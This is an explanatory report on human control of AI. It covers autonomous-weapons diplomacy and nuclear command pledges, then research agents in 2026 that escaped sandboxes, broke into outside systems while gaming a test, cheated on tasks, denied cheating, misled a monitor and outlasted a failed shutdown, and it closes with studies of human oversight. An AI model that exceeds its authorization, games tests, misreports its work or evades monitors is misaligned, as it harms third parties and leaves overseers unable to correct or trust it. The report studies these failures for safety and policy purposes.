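Governments agreed on even the general principle only because they could interpret it differently. A commentary on the report, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" On the evening of the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said her government understood that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing law of war. She added that they did not require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use, and that the group's work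 should never become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria's delegate wanted the same text to be the basis for a binding protocol.

Russia's position shows that a government can endorse the principle of human control while giving up little. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate called human control an important way to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law, but said the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide". On that view, Russia can support human control without accepting any other government's judgment of whether it has enough.

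### The votes in New York and the decision in Geneva

The General Assembly took up autonomous weapons in 2023. Its First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does, backed a resolution by 164 votes to 5. The committee passed further resolutions by 161 to 3 in 2024 and by 156 to 5 in 2025. On 29 October 2026 the vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

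These totals barely changed, but the request became more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, while the 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States voted in favour in 2023, but in 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The figure of 163 overstates support for a treaty, because "an instrument" can be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign's own count, is a better guide to how many governments would accept binding rules, though according to JURIST it includes states that are merely open to negotiating them. Support for using the group's draft as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's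 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The decision was up to the CCW's parties, who met for their review conference in November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, had proposed that they negotiate a treaty and finish a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted the draft finished a year sooner. Under the consensus rule, neither proposal could pass if the United States or Russia objected.

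On 21 November the 128 parties stopped short of a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The American delegation had favoured voluntary norms. The Russian delegation raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

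The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The parties have moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, and have set a date. But the main dispute is unchanged, and the two governments that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 will be able to prevent a treaty in 2028. Guterres had wanted a treaty by 2026, as UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, noted.

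### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Human control has been easier to agree on for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every critical step in advising the president on nuclear use and in carrying out the president's orders. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) quotes this pledge alongside a March 2024 Chinese statement to the Security Council, which called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" at all times. The Chinese wording was broader and did not single out the decision to launch.

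In 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly pledged to maintain human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Together, the two statements cover all the recognised nuclear powers except Russia. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not join either statement.

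This worked better because there are only nine nuclear-armed states, the pledges concern a single decision that belongs to a handful of leaders, and no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. The pledges required their makers to give up almost nothing. They are also political promises that no outsider can check, and their wording matters. Suppose an AI system warns a president that two hundred missiles are on their way and that she has eight minutes. If she orders a launch, a human has made the decision, although the machine supplied nearly everything she knew. A pledge about the decision alone would not cover the machine's part, but the American pledge extends to actions that inform the decision.

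The Arms Control Association therefore asked for technical "tripwires" that would block any escalation to nuclear use without human approval, and for a joint statement by the five permanent members of the Security Council. Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist, made a related proposal in a 2023 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He suggested that the nuclear powers give national assurances and that the Council endorse them in a resolution, as it had endorsed earlier promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. He thought this would add some legal weight and could happen fairly quickly, but acknowledged that states can ignore such resolutions.

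The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, three days after the decision in Geneva, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Council that only humans should ever decide to use nuclear weapons, and warned that connecting AI to nuclear command and communications invites catastrophe. He also repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, negotiations that the CCW's parties had just declined to promise. The ICRC (2026), whose president Mirjana Spoljaric also addressed the Council, argued that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

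In the same speech, Guterres linked the military questions to frontier AI and repeated the call for a risk framework that he had made in Bridgetown the day before. "Humans must always retain control over life-and-death decisions," he said. At a similar debate in September 2025, he had said "authority" instead of "control" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He probably meant the same thing both times, but a president who has every right to decide, and only eight minutes of unverified machine output to go on, has authority without much control.

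An open debate does not commit any government to anything. In the 2025 debate, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said that his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

### Do the lessons carry over to general-purpose AI?

A commander using a drone has two advantages over anyone overseeing a general-purpose AI agent. She plans one operation with a beginning and an end, whereas an agent may take thousands of small steps for each of millions of users who want different things. She also belongs to a chain of command, so it is usually possible to find out who approved what. Responsibility for an agent's actions is spread across the developer, the business that deploys the agent and the person who typed the request.

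Still, the limits on the drone have rough equivalents for an agent:

| Limit on a weapon | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | The tools, files and accounts it may use | One permitted tool, such as a web browser, can serve thousands of purposes |
| Area | The part of a network it must stay inside | The agent may find a gap that nobody knew about |
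| Duration | A time limit on each task | Programs that the agent has started may keep running |
| Number of attacks | A cap on payments, deletions or messages | Many harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm |
| Deactivation | Ending the task and cancelling the agent's passwords | Other copies may be running elsewhere |

The equivalents are useful because an inspector could at least partly test each of them. A company can pass or fail a rule that an agent must stop within a minute of an order, but not a rule that the agent must be under "appropriate" control. If a future UN framework on frontier AI borrows anything from Geneva, it should borrow the list of measures rather than the formula above it.

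The difference between weapons and AI agents is also narrowing. Militaries are interested in swarms, in which many cheap drones coordinate among themselves. UNRIC describes direct human control over a swarm as both impossible and counterproductive, because the drones have to make their own decisions to act as a swarm. Much like the manager of a large group of AI agents, a swarm's commander can set boundaries and call off the operation, but she cannot supervise each move.

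The Geneva group also set a useful precedent in how it described the weapons it was discussing. Before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded that the description depended on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on what it was designed for or its primary function. A description based on capability suits general-purpose models even better, since they have no primary function.

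The analogy between autonomous weapons and advanced AI is weakest in law. When diplomats could not agree on how much control is "context-appropriate", they could fall back on the law of war, which already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Control was sufficient if it allowed an attacker to comply with those rules. No comparable body of international law covers an agent that writes software, books travel and answers medical questions. A treaty requiring "appropriate human control" of frontier AI would therefore leave the purpose of that control undefined unless negotiators also wrote the underlying standards.

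Cleobury pointed to two other difficulties. Checking how someone uses AI is harder than checking a physical object such as a weapon, and many of the main actors in AI are private companies, which do not normally take part in arms control talks. The role of companies could make agreement easier, however. In Geneva, governments are negotiating limits on their own armed forces, which they are reluctant to accept. But governments routinely regulate companies, and a minister who would never let foreigners restrict her army might accept common safety tests for a software firm. She is less likely to do so if she sees the firm as a national asset in a race with a rival, as Kratsios's remarks suggest the American government did.

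The most worrying precedent is that the group used vague wording to reach agreement among governments that disagreed about nearly everything. It also dropped some of the more specific provisions as the deadline approached. Negotiators on frontier AI will be tempted to do the same, because every government can agree to the phrase "human control", while some would reject a mandatory shutdown test. Majority voting would avoid the veto, but as Cleobury noted, states that take arms talks to the General Assembly to escape the consensus rule tend to end up with agreements that the key states do not join.

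The December draft would have had states ensure that a system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. This was one of the subjects that France's delegate found missing from the September report, and it would matter even more for AI agents than for weapons. Most of the other measures rely on a machine staying inside the limits people set for it. It is fair to expect that of a drone with a fixed program and a timer, but the agents in the OpenAI tests had got past their network restrictions.

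## Can developers reliably direct and stop their most advanced systems?

Developers can stop their own systems once they decide to, and they did so several times in 2026. They had more trouble getting the systems to follow instructions and noticing quickly when the systems didn't. The best-documented failure occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI published a timeline, outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour, and the UN's Scientific Panel devoted its first thematic brief to it.

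### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing research models that it did not plan to release. Some of the tests measured how well a model could break into software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside, and they had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In many runs, the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they did both, and some broke into Hugging Face's live systems. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, no human directed the individual steps.

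OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unplanned internet access to 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know how much the agents were communicating. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed the hole it knew about, withdrew exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but by 8 July the agents were online again.

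Over the following days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, on 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters that same day. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI made it public the next day. OpenAI then quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs.

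Staff stopped the agents fairly quickly once they understood what was happening, but reaching that understanding took more than seven weeks from the first unplanned internet access. Meanwhile, the activity had grown to involve about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July alone, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

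The agents were trying to cheat on a test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for good results. A model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and many that already had the answer kept going for days because they wrongly inferred that the scoring program also checked how they had found it.

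In its written reasoning, one of the agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution." Clearer instructions would help an agent that misunderstands its limits, but they may not help much when an agent describes a limit correctly and then looks for a reason to cross it.

### What the Scientific Panel concluded

The Panel published its brief on 21 September. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said researchers had for years feared that people could lose control of an AI system if three conditions coincided: its goal conflicts with what people intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. In the Panel's view, all three coincided in a real system that summer. The system's goal was to achieve a test score by any available route, it was skilled at finding faults in software,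 and the sandbox it ran in had gaps.

Removing any one of the three might have prevented the break-in. Developers do not want to remove capability, because that is what they sell. They therefore try to correct the goal through training and limit the system's access to its environment, with monitoring and shutdown as a backup if those measures fail.

The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that systems will stay controllable. It made no recommendations, though it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might borrow.

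The Panel also did not investigate the incident itself. It relied on what the two companies had disclosed, on wider research, and on an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's researchers and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR had agreed to answer specific questions, not to find the root cause. Much of what the public knows therefore comes from OpenAI. Its account is fairly credible because it is unflattering to the company, but no government inspector has published a check of it.

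### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to look for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August the company found records that its search had missed, including a fourth incident from January, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found no other case as serious.

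All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same contractor. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

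The first search found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not show how often Claude would misbehave if it found a way out, because most runs may never have offered one. When Anthropic later recreated a similar situation on purpose, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic, its contractor and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July all failed to notice the first three incidents as they happened.

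### Training models to accept correction

The first part of technical control is training a model to let people correct it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, asks the model to prioritize safety when its aims conflict. Safety here mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may object to a task or refuse it, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape a shutdown.

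The argument for this priority is that training may give a model bad values without anyone noticing. Accepting correction lets people find and repair bad values, and little is lost if the values are already good.

Training can fail because a developer rewards a model for many things at once. A model that has learned to respect oversight has also learned, over a vast number of exercises, to finish the task. Anthropic's safety training did not stop the Claude models in the first three incidents. Anthropic found that more safety exercises reduce biased reasoning, its term for a model's habit of interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. But the company could not identify a single cause of the problem in Mythos 5, so it does not know exactly what to fix.

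OpenAI acknowledged in November that, given the current state of research, developers cannot rely on alignment (training a model to behave as they intend) alone to prevent harm, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

The best public comparison between developers is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

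| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

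Some of the strongest models cheat least, which suggests that cheating is not an inevitable result of capability. But even a model with a low rate of cheating can be unreliable. If a business gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day and the rate held, the model would cheat on about 80 of them. How much that matters depends on the tasks, since cheating on a spreadsheet would usually do far less harm than cheating on commands to a power station.

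The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found higher rates in hacking tests of older models. Across 475 runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, most of the models did not admit to cheating. The institute calls its figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. The two sets of tests are too different to show how much the newer models have improved.

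### Limits on access

Because training is unreliable, developers also restrict which files, tools and networks an agent can use. Ideally, these restrictions hold no matter what the agent tries to do.

OpenAI relies mainly on containment while a model is still in research, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It rebuilt that containment after the summer and now trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three separate layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these layers. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but it misses any that the attacking models cannot find.

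Even a well-built boundary depends on everyone who maintains it. Anthropic's boundary failed because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. On 20 September, after OpenAI had begun tightening its security, one of its research models found another gap and sent a question to an outside chatbot.

Containment also has a commercial limit, because an agent with no access to outside systems is of little use. When OpenAI moves a model from research to use by its own staff, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on training and monitoring from then on.

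### Monitoring

Monitoring means watching what a model does, and often what it writes to itself while working through a problem. People could never read it all, so other AI models do most of the reading and pass suspicious cases to staff. OpenAI monitors all of its frontier models' output during research and internal use. This takes 20% extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

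A model's written reasoning is useful evidence because it can show an intention to cheat before the model cheats. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that it does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor accepted the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated and raised no alarm. Another set of Anthropic's monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that judges actions seems harder to mislead than one that relies on the model's explanation of them.

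Monitoring also achieves nothing unless somebody acts on what it finds. The OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages in May, but there was no working route from that team to someone who understood their significance and could intervene. Better software would only partly fix that. A system can also produce more than human reviewers can absorb.

### Shutdown

OpenAI's research model contacted the outside chatbot on 20 September. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

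OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from that day until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two pauses are decent evidence that a developer can halt its own work when it wants to. Halting an agent in the middle of a harmful action is a different problem, because the developer may have only minutes to act.

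The company's answer is Control Room, a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is running. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI is working to eliminate this delay, which arises because the system temporarily stores each job's permission to run. The computers that run the model carry out the stop, so it does not depend on the model's cooperation or on researchers building off switches into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

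Thirty-five seconds is much faster than two and a half hours, but the count starts only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. In July OpenAI took weeks to reach that decision, and who has the right to give the order is a separate question. The system also covers only OpenAI's research computers, so it cannot stop a copy of a model running elsewhere, and it cannot undo what an agent has already done. Mythos 5's harmful code was public for about an hour, and ending the model's run would not have removed the code from the 15 systems that installed it.

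A shutdown system is also only as secure as the computers it runs on. The agents in July had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. If agents could do the same to the computers that enforce a shutdown, the shutdown might fail. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* had already warned in July that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," it said, as Rudaw reported.

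### When a model recognises the test

Almost all the evidence that a model is safe to release comes from tests, in which testers watch what the model does and infer what it will do in use. This works only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

An AI model could behave well only when tested, even without scheming. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced emissions only then. The cars passed, but regulators could not learn from the results how much the cars emitted on the road. Developers could produce an AI model that behaves similarly without intending to, because training might reward behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test.

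A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real. Anthropic ran into the second problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic cannot tell how far the results apply to the real world. Gray Swan's low cheating rates could understate real-world cheating if the models recognised the scenarios as tests, although nothing in the rates shows that they did.

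Models can also be wrong about what a test measures. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completely misread what was being measured in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game one set of tests by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. This is mildly reassuring about the model's skill at gaming tests, but those samples were still no longer measuring its ordinary behaviour.

Testers could make their tests harder to recognise by making them more realistic, but a realistic test of an agent may need real websites and a real internet connection, which could let the agent harm people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a hacking test in which the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems.

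Both companies have seen their tests miss important failures. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in its incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, then paused access after discovering new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. OpenAI now wants a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, before frontier training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

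### Were these ordinary security failures?

These events can also be read more simply, as companies failing to take routine precautions. OpenAI put capable hacking software in a sandbox with a way out, weakened its safeguards, and failed to follow up a warning. Anthropic's contractor left a connection open. On this view, talk of "rogue" agents is misleading because it suggests machines with plans of their own and distracts from the companies' mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes the four incidents to a fault in the supply chain for tests, rather than to separate failures by models.

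Much of this is correct. The agents had instructions to break into systems, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude pursued any goal beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The company also thinks none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

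Anthropic has since changed its mind, and its reasons are the best evidence against the purely sceptical reading. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw to make its surroundings look more clearly real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often once there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An open connection explains how these models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 kept going. The British case is even harder to blame on a misconfiguration, because the testers had provided the internet access on purpose.

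The Panel accepts the security explanation as the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the OpenAI incident. But it is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Safeguards designed today might then stop working once agents can understand them and plan around them.

The Panel's argument is more convincing, although "goals of their own" overstates what the agents were doing, which was trying to score well on a test. The sandbox had security flaws, but the agents' behaviour was also a problem. Ordinary software mostly stays inside even a badly built sandbox because it doesn't search for a way out. A developer that treats the incident only as a security failure will close the gaps it knows about. OpenAI did this on 5 July, and the agents were back online three days later.

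## Does adding a human overseer give real control?

Most rules that call for human control of AI require a person to review what the system does. For example, a caseworker confirms a program's decision to refuse someone a benefit, or a programmer clicks "approve" before an agent runs a command. This requirement is easy to write into law and makes somebody responsible, but it gives people control only if the reviewer can tell when the system is wrong, which she often can't.

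In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. The policies assumed that people can do this effectively, but the research he reviewed suggested that they mostly cannot. Green also argued that such policies do harm, because they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and allow both the agency and its supplier to blame the overseer when a tool hurts someone. He proposed "institutional oversight" instead, which would require an agency to present evidence that its human checks work and get public approval for its plan before using an algorithm.

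### Why overseers miss errors

Automation bias usually starts sensibly. If an agent has been right 500 times, checking its next answer as carefully as its first is usually a waste of time. So the overseer checks less, and she isn't looking when the agent makes an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes one AI user as saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

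Overseers can also lose the skill they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the machine takes over the routine work that gave people practice and leaves them the emergencies. Some evidence of this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% of those done without the aid afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop.

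An overseer who lacks attention or skill can still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but other people had designed the automation and decided how much practice the pilots got.

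A programmer who approves 200 of an agent's commands a day is in a similar position. If the 143rd command deletes a customer database, the log will show that she approved it, and her employer can truthfully say that a human was in the loop.

### What people caught in experiments

The broadest evidence on people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI system together did better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be better than people at more and more tasks.

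Most of these experiments measured average performance, but an overseer's main job is to stop rare disasters. Overseers might therefore still be worth having even if they make ordinary decisions slightly worse. Several experiments from 2026 tested more directly whether people stop an agent that is doing something wrong.

The largest comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

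Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this, since it was about to replace human approval with the AI reviewer for most of its customers. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes couldn't damage their own data, so a careful engineer guarding her own company's systems would probably do better than 13.6%. It is harder to attribute the decline over a session to low stakes, because the stakes were equally low at the beginning.

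Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 programmers working with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code which passed all the visible checks. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. Carelessness was not the main problem, since they did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of those tasks, but they often checked the wrong thing. In 34 of the 43 tasks they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

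People seem to do worse still when an attacker has compromised the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people use compromised agents for ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Among those who saw only a standing security notice, 8.6% noticed anything odd. Technical professionals did no better than other participants.

People's sense of control over an AI agent is a poor guide to how much control they have. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or blocked each action individually, some had help from an AI reviewer, and some set standing rules in advance. Those with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the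 excess actions, the lowest share of the three groups, but felt as much in control as the others.

### When human review helped

In Yan's study, participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and still let the agent complete 94.1% of what it was supposed to do. Their real protection was probably somewhat better, because the excess action they approved most often, by 30 votes to 4, was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would hardly mind. Excluding that call, they blocked about two thirds of the excess actions.

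The standing rules did worse largely because people put off deciding. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved two thirds of the excess actions. A rule such as "never read my bank records" would have protected them better than a rule to ask.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which better information made a large difference. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called "report", then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

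Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The figure fell to 32.5% among those shown the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, and to 24.2% when the screen also connected the steps by stating that the attachment came from raw invoices and was about to go to the auditor. With only 20 people in each group, the drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be chance. The median decision on the screen that connected the steps took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and people also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

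Participants also fixed more hidden faults after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first solutions had performed. The share they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They chose more relevant checks and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. But the effect of seeing an agent fail may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between.

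Programming skill also mattered. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 16.7%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results make the loss of skill more worrying, because an organisation that hands its programming to agents may gradually lose the people best able to check them.

Anthropic's customers judge its coding agent more independently when they have something substantial to review. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Many rejected plans were presumably unwelcome rather than dangerous, and most commands are safe. Still, reading one plan before the work starts involves more judgement than clicking through 50 commands during it.

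*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that neither testing an AI agent before release nor checking its finished output reliably catches its errors, so someone has to supervise it while it works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the overseer needs the right evidence before the agent does damage.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. The design must let an overseer:

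- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching a face on camera to a police list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

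"High-risk" covers two groups of systems. One is AI used for sensitive purposes, including hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other is AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. A frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 14 would apply to an agent that screens job applicants. It usually would not apply to one that writes software for a shop, and it would not apply to the research agents that broke into Hugging Face.

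None of this applies yet. The duties for the first group were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier, according to the National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the technical standards on how to comply are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines and a single published standard, on quality management.

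Article 14 is better than a bare requirement for a human signature because it includes the power to override and stop the system. But it mostly concerns what overseers should be able to do, and a developer could provide every item on the list without anyone measuring how many errors overseers catch. Making overseers aware of automation bias is a particularly modest aim. Three quarters of participants in Li and colleagues' experiment had said beforehand that they were confident of spotting problems with AI.

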